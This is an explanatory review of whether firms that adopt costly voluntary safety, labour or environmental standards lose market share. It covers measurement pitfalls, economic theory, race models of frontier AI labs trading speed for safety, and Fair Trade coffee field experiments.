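# Do firms that adopt costly voluntary safety standards lose market share?

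## What counts as a costly voluntary standard, and how is lost market share measured?

A voluntary standard is a rule on safety, labour or the environment that a firm adopts even though no law requires it. For example, a coffee roaster may buy its beans on Fairtrade terms when it could legally buy cheaper ones. Following such a standard is usually costly, so the firm may have to charge more than its rivals, earn less on each sale or turn some customers away. It may then lose market share, which is its sales as a fraction of all sales in its market.

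The question matters for frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because several have published safety frameworks containing promises that rivals are not legally required to make. These frameworks are policies on which dangers a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If keeping such promises makes a lab lose customers, competition will tend to weaken them. Otherwise, a lab that weakens its promises has little basis for blaming competition.

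### Standards, pledges and certification

*Technical barriers to trade*, a guide from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that in World Trade Organization usage, firms may choose whether to comply with a "standard" but must comply with a "technical regulation". A standard becomes a technical regulation once a law mandates it. *Voluntary Sustainability Standards*, an introduction by the United Nations trade and development agency (UNCTAD), uses "standard" more narrowly, for market-driven certifications such as Fairtrade, Rainforest Alliance and the Forest Stewardship Council's scheme for wood and paper. The broader sense is more useful here because many firms follow rules that nobody checks.

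Voluntary standards are common. Sarmiento, Bermúdez and Verma (2025), in *The Use of Voluntary Sustainability Standards (VSSs) in Trade Policy*, cite a count of more than 300 sustainability standards in operation, from agriculture to mining. Issuers include governments, standards organisations, civic groups and trade associations, according to Aragon-Correa, Marcus and Vogel in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies*. A single firm can also write its own standard, which it can later change.

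A standard is voluntary if the law does not require it, but a firm's customers still might. Prakash, in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, gives the example of Ford, which required its suppliers to obtain certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A supplier that stays out risks losing its biggest customer. Some voluntary measures also save firms money. Under the Green Lights programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), firms received technical advice on efficient lighting, and Prakash reports that many saved enough on electricity to earn the equivalent of a 50% return on their investment. Such programmes cannot show whether good conduct loses customers, because even a purely selfish firm would join.

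A pledge is a public promise of future conduct, often with no outside check. For example, a supermarket might announce that it will sell only cage-free eggs five years from now. A larger example is the EPA's 33/50 programme of 1991, in which firms promised to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Prakash reports that the agency approached nearly 10,000 facilities and about 1,300 agreed.

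The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but leaves certification to others. Its *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The Forest Stewardship Council's tree mark on a box of tissues is a familiar example. Auditors vary in how independent they are. Prakash cites a ranking of audits by their credibility with outsiders, from least to most credible: the firm audits itself, managers from its industry association audit it, an external auditor paid by the firm does so, or an external auditor paid by someone else does.

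A label does not prove that anyone outside the firm has checked the product. Coglianese and Nash (2016) report in *Motivating Without Mandates* that for years manufacturers vouched for their own products to get the US government's Energy Star label for efficient appliances, until the agencies in charge tightened the procedure.

### Four kinds of cost

A one-off cost falls at the start, as when a garment factory fits fire doors or a farm pays for its first audit. The cost is the same whether the firm goes on to sell a thousand shirts or a million, so a large firm may hardly notice a sum that keeps a small one out. Sarmiento and colleagues warn that the expense of certification may cut small producers in developing countries off from markets.

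Other standards add a cost to every unit sold. A roaster that pays farmers an extra 50 cents a kilo must either charge more or earn less per bag for as long as it keeps to the standard.

The third kind is a delay or a limit on output. Suppose a toy maker holds back each new toy for three months of extra testing. The tests may be cheap, but the firm loses three months of sales, and it may lose some later sales too if a rival's toy reaches the shops during the delay. A fishing company that keeps its catch below its legal quota also gives up sales. These lost sales don't appear on any invoice, so a researcher who adds up a firm's spending on safety will miss them.

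Finally, a standard can require a firm to refuse business. A pharmacy chain that stops selling cigarettes immediately loses the revenue from them. The standard itself requires this loss, but other customers may or may not make up for it.

Many standards impose several of these costs at once, and evidence about one kind is a poor guide to the effects of another. Knowing whether shoppers will pay 50 cents more for certified coffee doesn't help much in predicting what happens to a firm that ships three months late.

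### What a firm can lose

Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, split a firm's competitiveness into an "ability to sell", measured by its market share or trade volumes, and an "ability to earn", measured by its turnover, value added or market value. They mostly discuss compulsory regulation, but the split applies equally to voluntary standards, and the two abilities can diverge.

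Sales growth is the outcome that firms like to announce, and it can hide a loss of share. Take a firm with sales of $20 million in a market of $100 million, a share of 20%. Over the next year its sales grow by 20%, to $24 million, while the market grows by 50%, to $150 million. Its share is now 24/150, or 16%. It has lost four percentage points, a fifth of the share it started with, in a year when its sales rose. In general:

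new share = old share × (1 + the firm's growth) ÷ (1 + the market's growth)

If a firm's sales grow by 20% while its market grows by 50%, it keeps four-fifths of its market share (1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8), whatever its starting size. In a shrinking market, a firm can gain share even while its sales fall.

A firm's market share depends on what is counted. Under its 2024 notice on defining markets in competition cases, the European Commission usually uses the value of sales, adds volume where that is informative, and uses measures such as active users, downloads or website visits where a product is free to use. It normally computes shares over one year and collects at least three years of data, with longer periods for markets with large, irregular orders. Market share also depends on how the market is defined. A roaster might have half of its country's certified coffee sales but only 2% of all coffee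 sales.

Market share by value and market share by volume differ when a standard brings a price premium, the extra price buyers pay for a product that meets the standard. In the invented example below, a firm adopts a standard that raises its cost per unit from $8 to $10. It raises its price from $10 to $12 and loses ten customers to rivals, who still charge $10.

| | Before adoption | After adoption |
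|---|---|---|
| Units the firm sells | 100 | 90 |
| Units rivals sell | 900 | 910 |
| Firm's sales | $1,000 | $1,080 |
| Share of volume | 10% | 9% |
| Share of value | 10% | 10.6% |
| Firm's profit | $200 | $180 |

This firm has lost market share by volume but gained it by value. Its sales are up, its profit is down, and it earns a premium of 20%. Someone could use accurate figures to argue either that the standard paid off or that it did not.

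Profit can also rise or fall while a firm's customers stay the same. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) studied a quality management standard in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*. They note anecdotal evidence that certification may improve a firm's internal quality or productivity, help it keep or increase its market share, or both. A rise in profit alone does not show which of these happened.

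Share price is an even less direct measure of market share, because it reflects what investors expect a firm to earn in all future years. It can fall on the day a firm pledges to adopt a standard, before any customers have left.

Survival should be measured separately because it distorts the other measures. A firm that closes drops out of the data, so if a standard drives the weakest adopters out of business, the average sales of the remaining adopters may look healthy. For this reason, *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), a study of nearly 1,000 companies in California, first tracked the death rate of firms and then examined the survivors' outcomes.

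### The selection effect and three ways around it

Firms choose whether to adopt a standard, and those that do already differ from the rest. When such a difference is mistaken for a result of the standard, it is called a selection effect. Coglianese and Nash explain that whatever leads a firm to join a voluntary programme, such as pressure from customers or its managers' values, also shapes how the firm behaves after joining. Joiners tend to be larger and to spend more on advertising, which might win them customers with or without a standard. The bias can also run the other way, as when a firm whose sales are already falling adopts a standard to rescue its reputation.

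The 33/50 programme illustrates the danger, although the outcome measured was pollution rather than sales. Some studies credited it with large cuts in toxic releases. But one study reviewed by Coglianese and Nash found that firms had made most of those cuts before the programme began, which suggests that they joined to get credit for work already done.

*Handbook on Impact Evaluation* treats the difficulty as a missing-data problem, because nobody can observe how a programme's participants would have fared without it. The missing outcome is the counterfactual, which the World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* defines as a statistical description of what would have happened in an alternative scenario. Each research design is a way to estimate the counterfactual.

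**Randomised trials.** A lottery decides which firms adopt the standard, so adopters and non-adopters differ beforehand only by chance. *Randomized Impact Evaluation* points out that following the same firms over time is not enough, because other things change too; a control group drawn by lot is exposed to the same changes. Researchers can seldom order a firm to adopt a costly standard, but they can label a product in some shops and not in others, or offer a random half of applicants free help with certification. Such trials tend to miss slow or large effects. A few weeks of shelf labels will not show how rivals respond over several years, and sales of one labelled product may not reflect the firm's total sales.

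Where no lottery is possible, a researcher can use **difference-in-differences**, which compares the change in adopters with the change in similar non-adopters over the same period. For example, if adopters' average market share rises from 10% to 11% after adoption, the standard appears to have raised it by one percentage point. But if the average share of similar non-adopters in other regions rises from 10% to 12% over the same period, the estimated effect is 1 − 2 = −1, a loss of one point. Any fixed difference between the groups cancels out.

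The method relies on the assumption, which nobody can fully check, that both groups would have changed alike had neither adopted. Javorcik and Sawada, working with Slovenian firms from 1987 to 2006, tried to make this assumption more credible by matching. They estimated how likely each firm was to seek ISO 9000 certification, paired certified firms with uncertified ones that had been about as likely to seek it, and then compared the changes. Matching accounts only for traits that appear in the data. If a new chief executive arrives, seeks certification and overhauls the sales force in the same year, the estimated effect of certification will include the effect of the sales overhaul.

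Comparing adopters with other firms can overstate the loss of market share, because the comparison firms may be the rivals who pick up the lost customers. Suppose two firms each have half the market, and one adopts a standard and loses five points to the other, leaving shares of 45% and 55%. The adopter's change is −5 and the rival's is +5, so subtracting one from the other gives a loss of ten points, twice the true figure. Comparison firms from another market avoid this double counting but are less similar to the adopter. A randomised trial among direct competitors has the same problem. If every firm adopts at once, there are no comparison firms left; Dechezleprêtre and Sato make the same point about regulation that falls on all firms equally.

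An event study measures how far a firm's share price or results around an announcement differ from what would otherwise be expected. The researcher uses past data to estimate how the firm's shares usually move with the market. If they usually move one for one, and on the day of a pledge the market rises by 1% while the shares fall by 1%, the unexplained change is −2%. Because the firm is compared with its own past, lasting differences between adopters and other firms do not affect the result.

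In an event study of share prices, the firm chooses the day it announces a pledge, and may announce it alongside good results. If the news leaks early, the price will have moved before the researcher starts measuring. Event studies also leave out unlisted firms, and they measure investors' guesses about profit. A 2% fall might mean that investors expect customers to leave, or expect the same customers to cost more to serve.

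### Adopting a standard and complying with it

An adopter is a firm that takes on a voluntary standard, whether or not it later complies. For example, the EPA's National Environmental Performance Track gave public recognition and lighter oversight to facilities that promised to do more than the law required. Coglianese and Nash report that when the agency's Inspector General examined the programme, many members had not met their commitments, and some exceeded their sector's average in both regulatory violations and toxic releases. Members' sales figures would therefore be a poor measure of how keeping such commitments affects sales, because many members had not kept them.

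Suppose 100 firms of equal size adopt a standard, but only 40 comply, and complying reduces the sales of each by 10%. The average loss among adopters is 4%, which understates the effect of complying. Comparing only the 40 with non-adopters reintroduces the selection effect, since the firms that comply may be the ones that find it easiest. If a lottery had decided who adopted, a researcher could recover the 10% figure by dividing the 4% average loss by the 40% compliance rate, provided that adopting without complying has no effect on sales. That assumption fails if the standard's label attracts customers to firms that don't comply.

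Certification narrows the gap but doesn't close it. An ISO 14001 certificate confirms that a facility has a system for managing its environmental impact, with goals and checks on progress, but it does not guarantee low emissions. Firms' own reports are even weaker evidence. Coglianese and Nash describe research on a US government registry of greenhouse gas cuts in which participants reported reductions selectively while their total emissions rose.

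## When does economic theory predict that adopters lose customers?

In the simplest market, where competing firms sell identical products, theory predicts that an adopter will lose all its customers if it raises its price to cover the standard. Suppose ten firms share 100 buyers equally. Each unit costs 10 to make, and competition has pushed the price down to 10, so no firm makes a profit. One firm then adopts a standard that raises its unit cost to 11. If it keeps its price at 10, it loses 1 on every sale. If it charges 11, all its buyers switch to firms that still charge 10, and its market share falls from 10% to zero. The same would happen if the standard added only a penny to the firm's unit cost and the firm raised its price by that penny.

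This result requires that buyers see no difference between the products, sellers have no margin to absorb the cost, and rivals have enough capacity to serve everyone who leaves. Most real markets don't meet all three conditions.

### When some buyers value the standard

Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 buyers would pay up to 12 for a product that meets the standard, when an ordinary one costs 10. The other 80 care only about price. A lone adopter can charge just under 12 and sell to all 20. Its share doubles to 20%, and it earns a margin of almost 1 on each sale, while the other firms earn no margin.

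That profit attracts imitators. Two adopters undercut each other until the price falls to their cost of 11, and they split the 20 buyers. If five firms adopt, each has four buyers.

| Number of adopters | Price of the product that meets the standard | Each adopter's share of volume | Each adopter's profit | Each other firm's share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just under 12 | 20% | almost 20 | 8.9% |
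| 2 | 11 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 11 | 4% | 0 | 16% |

Adopters gain share only while the fraction of firms that adopt is smaller than the fraction of buyers who will pay enough. Here 20% of buyers will pay enough, so if one of the ten firms adopts, it gains share. If two adopt, they break even, and if more adopt, they lose share. Two careful studies of the same standard could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one followed the first adopter and the other followed the fifth.

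The gain also disappears if the standard costs too much. If it added 3 to unit cost, the adopter would have to charge at least 13, which none of the 20 would pay. They also won't pay extra if they can't tell which products meet the standard, which is why sellers pay for certification.

A firm can also limit its risk by applying the standard to only some of its products. A lone adopter that also kept its ordinary product would sell to the 20 and to one-tenth of the other 80, for a market share of 28%. Some standards rule this out because they cover everything the firm does. A shirt factory, for example, can't easily apply a workplace safety standard to only some customers' orders.

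### Does competition punish scruples?

The firms in this example adopt the standard only to sell more. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, instead starts from an owner who values good conduct for its own sake and pays for it out of income. The owner wants more good conduct when rich and less when poor, as people do with most things they buy.

Suppose a shoe factory owner refuses to employ children. Children are cheaper to hire than adults, so a rival that employs them can lower its price. The owner must match that price or lose orders, and income falls either way. As income falls, the owner becomes less willing to pay for an adult workforce, and eventually hires children or closes. This can happen even if none of the owners are greedy. Shleifer finds the same sequence when firms bribe officials to reduce their taxes and pass the savings on to customers, which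 forces honest rivals to follow.

Owners with more profit can maintain a costly standard for longer. Shleifer argues that protesters can persuade Nike to avoid child labour because its brand earns profits that it can spend on good conduct. A subcontractor without such a brand can't wait for public opinion to reward it, because "in the short run people want cheaper shoes".

The damage from adopting a costly standard is hard to see in market-share data. A firm with a large enough profit margin can absorb the cost without raising its price and keep its customers. A firm with a thinner margin may drop the standard before many customers have left.

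Shleifer expects competition to improve conduct in the long run because it makes societies richer, and richer people will pay more for ethical behaviour. Bartling, Valero and Weber found some support for the link between income and ethical spending in a laboratory experiment, where the socially responsible share of consumption rose when consumers' incomes grew.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) show in *The Morality of Markets* that, under certain assumptions, fiercer competition doesn't lower the standard that a supplier chooses. They reach this result while granting that a strict supplier may face buyers who prefer a lax one, such as patients who want more painkillers than they should have. They challenge the wider belief that competition erodes ethics. Firms often defend bad conduct by arguing that if they refuse a trade, someone else will make it. In climate policy the excuse becomes "If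 I reduce my carbon footprint, I will lose market share".

In their model, each supplier picks a price and a level of ethical conduct, *a*. It chooses the level at which

α × W′(*a*) = c′(*a*) + φ′(*a*)

The left side is the value the supplier places on a slightly higher standard. W′ is the extra benefit to society per unit sold, and α is the weight the supplier gives that benefit relative to profit. On the right, c′ is the extra cost of making each unit, and φ′ is the extra burden on the buyer, which is negative if the buyer likes the standard. The equation doesn't include the number of rivals or how easily buyers switch.

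Competition increases the number of customers a firm loses by adopting a standard that buyers dislike, but it also reduces the profit on each customer, and the two effects cancel out. For example, a firm might lose two customers worth 5 each in profit in a market with little competition, or ten customers worth 1 each in a highly competitive market. It loses 10 in profit in both cases.

The result depends on three assumptions. Suppliers care about the effects of their conduct in proportion to how much they sell, the cost of better conduct also rises in proportion to sales, and suppliers can change their prices freely. The last assumption matters most for market share. If a firm can keep buyers who dislike the standard by lowering its price, the standard reduces its profit but does not change its market share.

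Some firms can't cut their prices. A regulator may set the price, as for taxis and some doctors, or a platform may set it, as for some apps. When the price is fixed, more competition worsens conduct if buyers prefer lax suppliers, but improves it if they prefer strict ones. A supplier that is only breaking even can't cut its price either. Dewatripont and Tirole find that where buyers prefer lax conduct, non-profits and unusually ethical firms in this position copy their less ethical rivals unless something shields them from competition.

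The two theories therefore agree about firms with no profit to spare but disagree about firms that still make money. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model α is fixed, so an owner whose profit has halved will still give up as much for good conduct as before. In Shleifer's model the owner will give up less. Theory can't determine which model fits better, because that depends on how owners behave.

Small firms may also be able to avoid losing customers by serving a niche. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, shows that a market with many small competitors can resist misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by retreating into niches. The 20 willing buyers in the worked example are such a niche.

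### Laboratory markets

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, used a laboratory product market to test whether responsible conduct would survive. Sellers could offer a product that was cheap to make but harmed third parties, or one that cost more but did less harm. If buyers cared only about price, the costlier product should have disappeared. In the first study, in Switzerland, many buyers and sellers persistently avoided the harm, and the responsible product sold at a higher price.

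An earlier version of the study, Bartling and Weber's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2013), reported that this behaviour generally persisted when more sellers competed and when buyers had less information. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2019. The replication found that people were almost as willing to avoid harm when it was spread thinly as when it was concentrated.

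These results are evidence against the model with identical products, and they are consistent with the view that stronger competition doesn't necessarily make sellers behave worse. They are weaker evidence against Shleifer's argument, which is about owners whose livelihoods depend on matching a rival's price. The reported results also describe the product mix and price premium of the whole market, so they don't show whether a seller who switched to the responsible product gained or lost customers.

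### Gains that come from the law

An adopter can also gain when no buyer cares about the standard, if adopting it changes what the law requires.

Adopters may lose customers when a voluntary standard heads off regulation, because firms that don't adopt it also escape the regulation. Suppose a government is considering a rule that would add 3 to the unit cost of each of an industry's ten firms, but would drop the idea if the industry adopted a voluntary standard that adds 1. All ten firms would be better off adopting the standard than facing the rule. But if nine adopters are enough to satisfy the government, the tenth firm does best by staying out, because it avoids the rule and can undercut the other nine. This is called free riding, which means benefiting from a shared standard without paying for it. A dominant firm might adopt anyway, knowing that the government will act if it doesn't.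 It would lose some customers to free riders but still be better off than under the rule, so a fall in market share does not prove that adopting was a mistake.

Alternatively, the adopter may want the standard to become law because that would raise its rivals' costs. Suppose the adopter has learned to meet the standard for an extra 1 per unit, while its rivals would at first spend an extra 3. Once the standard is compulsory, the adopter's unit cost is 11 and its rivals' is 13, so the adopter can charge just under 13 and take every customer it has the capacity to serve, at a margin of almost 2. It may have had hardly any customers before the law passed, so a study that ended then would record a loss and miss the larger gain that followed.

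An early adopter that lobbies for regulation therefore invites suspicion. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that critics of proposals to slow AI development warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

### Markets where being first matters most

In an ordinary market, a firm that loses customers can win them back later with a lower price, but this is harder where early customers bring a lasting advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developers who delay a model's release for extra testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

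*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product immediately or test it first. If only one firm releases immediately, it has the whole market for one period. If its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters, because early users supply data that improve the product and customers find it hard to switch. If the product proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and leaves the market to its rival.

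Suppose a firm that releases its product early keeps 70% of the market if the product proves safe. A rival that waits and then releases a safe product gets 30% of the market if the early product was safe and 100% if it wasn't. If the early product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the cautious firm's expected share once both have had a chance to enter is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 100% = 44%. If both firms had waited, it could have expected about half. Being the only one to wait raises its expected share above half if the chance that the early product is unsafe is above roughly 29%.

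This calculation assumes the two risks are unrelated. AI products often share the same foundations, so when one is unsafe the other probably is too, and the cautious firm is less likely to take over the market. Choi and colleagues find that this similarity makes premature release more likely. But if the products are very similar and testing reveals little, each firm can instead hold back, hoping to learn from the other's release.

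In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a winner-takes-all race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

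Consider a team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

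or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

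The value of µ also determines how much a team's chance of winning falls if it alone becomes more careful. Two teams with the same safety level, neither knowing its own or the other's capability, each have a 50% chance of winning. If one raises its safety level by 0.1, its chance falls to about 40% when µ is 1, but only to about 49% when µ is 10 and skill matters much more than risk-taking. The model has no customers, so the runner-up can't make sales and the winner can't benefit from a reputation for safety.

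*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, the model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a firm that quit would lose its chance of winning and still suffer any catastrophe a rival caused.

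The same account gives a more charitable reason for a firm to want regulation, which is that common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. It also reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about acting alone. In Gan's model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. Labs that are level each have a one-in-three chance of winning. A lab that finishes six weeks behind two level rivals has a 31% chance, and one that finishes a year behind has a 17% chance. Gan set the value of a lead so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so these figures illustrate how a longer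 delay lowers a lab's chance of winning and are not estimates for real companies.

In Gan's main scenario, three labs race and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops its research on more capable models, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to such research from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. It falls to 6% if all three labs almost stop. Gan's formulas imply that a lab that almost stops alone sees its chance of winning the prize drop from a third to about 1%. Its rivals slow down, as in the Chicago model, but far too little to protect its position.

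Under other assumptions, even a firm that cares only about profit can gain from restraint. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances steadily. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At levels in between, both patterns are stable. The follower keeps racing during a pause, so the leader loses some or all of its lead, but it pauses to protect its own future profits.

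The models also give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know more about one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, but a firm that can't see its rival speeding up can't respond until the rival has built a lead.

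Most of these race models treat safety as something that slows a firm down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a common name, the "alignment tax", for the computing power and time that safety work takes away from development. But some safety work also makes a product better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety work and product improvement are hard to separate, and that fierce competition should therefore push AI firms to prevent many kinds of accident. For example, a company that buys an AI system to answer its customers' emails doesn't want one that insults them. The same paper argues that firms neglect catastrophic risks, so the race models may describe work on preventing catastrophes better than they describe other safety work.

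### When an adopter should lose share

Together, these theories imply predictions that sales data and company records can test:

- **Price.** An adopter should lose share by volume when it charges more extra than enough of its buyers will pay. The loss should be largest where products are otherwise alike. Sales of fair-trade goods at different prices can test this.
- **Crowding.** Early adopters should do better than late ones, unless the number of willing buyers grows as fast as the number of adopters.
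- **Margins.** Firms with high margins should keep their customers and earn less. Firms with thin margins, or with prices they can't change, should lose share if buyers dislike the standard, or else abandon it.
- **Scope.** A standard that covers everything a firm sells should cost it more customers than one that covers a single product line.
- **Delay.** Losses should grow with the length of a delay and with the difficulty of switching suppliers. They should shrink or reverse if the rival that released first has a serious safety failure.
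- **Coverage.** If all competitors adopt and comply, their shares should change little. If some stay out, the adopters should lose customers to them, and an industry agreement should come under strain.
- **Law.** If a voluntary standard later becomes compulsory, firms that already meet it cheaply should regain share from those that don't.

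## Do shoppers buy certified products when they cost more?

Some shoppers pay more for certified products, but others switch when they see a cheaper product on the same shelf. The clearest evidence comes from coffee, the biggest Fair Trade product. Fair Trade growers receive a guaranteed minimum price, plus a premium for community projects such as schools.

### A label and a price rise in 26 supermarkets

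In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) ran two experiments in 26 New England stores of a large US grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French Roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, both sold from self-service bins.

The first experiment tested the label alone, with prices unchanged. Hainmueller and colleagues paired similar stores and randomly chose one of each pair to put a Fair Trade label on the two bins. The other store used a placebo label of the same size and colour that carried only the supplier's brand name. The placebo controlled for the attention that any new label might attract. After four weeks the stores swapped labels for another four weeks.

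At an equal price, sales of the two coffees were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label (about 8% for the French Roast and 13% for the blend). Some of the increase probably came from the French Roast's closest substitute, an uncertified extra-dark version, whose sales fell by about 9%. Total sales of loose coffee rose by only 1.6%, which could be chance.

In the second experiment, all the stores displayed Fair Trade labels, but half of them raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound. Those stores used their labels to tell shoppers that the price supported Fair Trade. The two groups of stores again swapped halfway through. The table below applies the measured changes in volume to an average store's weekly sales of 17.2 pounds of French Roast and 9.1 pounds of the blend.

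| | French Roast | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Price per pound | $11.99 to $12.99 (+8%) | $10.99 to $11.99 (+9%) |
| Change in pounds sold | +2% | −30% |
| Weekly revenue per store | $206 to $228 | $100 to $76 |
| Change in revenue | +11% | −24% |

Combined revenue from the two coffees barely changed, falling from $306 to $304, while the number of pounds sold fell 9%. The stores were selling the same certified beans as before, so their profit on the two coffees probably rose. A firm that had just adopted the standard would have had to pay for it out of the extra dollar.

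The result for the French Roast is imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for the change in pounds sold runs from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 18%, and at the low end revenue would have fallen by about 6%. For the blend, revenue would have fallen at every point in the confidence interval.

Hainmueller and colleagues compared these responses with the chain's past sales, when a 1% change in the price of any of these coffees changed its sales by about 4% in the opposite direction. At that rate, an 8% price rise would have reduced French Roast sales by about a third, but they did not fall when the label linked the rise to Fair Trade. The blend's buyers reacted much as they had to past price changes. The comparison is imperfect because those past changes were week-long discounts, and shoppers may respond differently to a rise.

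The blend also had a close rival in Colombian Supremo, the only other loose coffee priced at $10.99 before the increase. When the blend's price went up, sales of the Colombian rose by almost 16%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. One company supplied all the loose coffee, so a shopper who switched to the Colombian was still a customer of both the store and the supplier. A firm that sold only the blend would have lost 30% of its volume.

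These shoppers may not be typical. The chain charged relatively high prices and was known for supporting environmental and social causes, which suggests that its customers were richer than most or more sympathetic to such causes. But the experiments took place during a deep recession, when shoppers were probably more careful with money than usual.

### Bargain hunters on eBay

In another paper, *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin tested the label on people looking for bargains. Between March 2007 and August 2009, they ran 130 pairs of eBay auctions for three one-pound bags of coffee. Both auctions in a pair offered the same beans from the same seller at the same time, but one listing carried the Fair Trade logo and the other a meaningless "Premium Coffee" logo.

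Buyers paid a much smaller premium than the reported average of 23%. The average winning bid was $9.60 with the Fair Trade logo and $8.28 without it, a difference of 16%. The 23% figure is the average of the percentage differences within each pair of auctions, so auctions that ended at very low prices count as much as the rest. Including the nearly $9 buyers paid for shipping, the Fair Trade coffee cost about 8% more.

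Hiscox and colleagues give more weight to the figures without shipping, because eBay shoppers tend to overlook shipping costs when they bid. The extra money, $1.32 per auction or 44 cents a pound, is a more useful figure for a seller who has to recover the cost of a standard.

The Fair Trade coffee sold for more in 62% of the pairs. Two keen bidders are enough to push up the price in an auction, so these results show that some people will pay extra but not how many, and a supermarket needs thousands of such buyers.

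Labels have also changed what people buy in other settings. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *Buying Green*, ran experiments with Gap in 419 retail stores and 155 outlet stores. Labels describing a programme to cut water pollution from washing jeans substantially raised sales among female shoppers. Schulze Tilling studied more than 120,000 purchases in a student canteen and found that carbon labels changed choices about as much as a carbon tax of €120 a tonne would. Such a tax would add 24 cents to the price of a meal that causes two kilograms of emissions.

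### Why surveys overstate what people will pay

Surveys suggest a much larger market for certified products than sales do. In a 1999 poll that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. In 2006, more than 75% of surveyed US coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more a pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half would pay at least a dollar more. Yet a few years later, Fair Trade coffee made up just over 3% of US retail coffee sales.

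One reason for the gap is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good. Respondents can tell an interviewer they would pay an extra dollar for coffee without having to spend it. The interviewer also explains the standard and asks them to think about it, whereas a shopper in a hurry may never look at the label.

In one early shop test that Hiscox and colleagues describe, researchers offered two identical groups of athletic socks and labelled one as made under good working conditions. When both cost the same, only 43% of customers bought the labelled socks. When the labelled socks cost more, about 25% did. Some customers may not have noticed or believed the label, since the socks were otherwise the same.

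The supermarket price test seems to give the surveys only limited support. The blend kept 70% of its volume after a $1 price rise, but its buyers had already chosen that coffee over others. The two Fair Trade coffees together made up only about 18% of the chain's loose coffee sales, even though they cost no more than similar uncertified ones.

Although surveys overstate what people will pay for certified products, low sales don't prove that demand is low. Shoppers can't buy one that their shop doesn't stock, and before the experiments this chain had barely advertised that its coffee was Fair Trade.

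### From one shelf to a whole market

*Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?* (Teisl, Roe and Hicks, 2002) looks for slower effects by following a label on canned tuna for more than five years. In the late 1980s, American consumers learned that boats in the eastern Pacific were catching tuna by encircling the dolphins that swam with them, and were killing many of the dolphins. After television showed footage of this and campaigners called for boycotts, the three largest canners in the US market announced a dolphin-safe label in April 1990, and other canners quickly followed.

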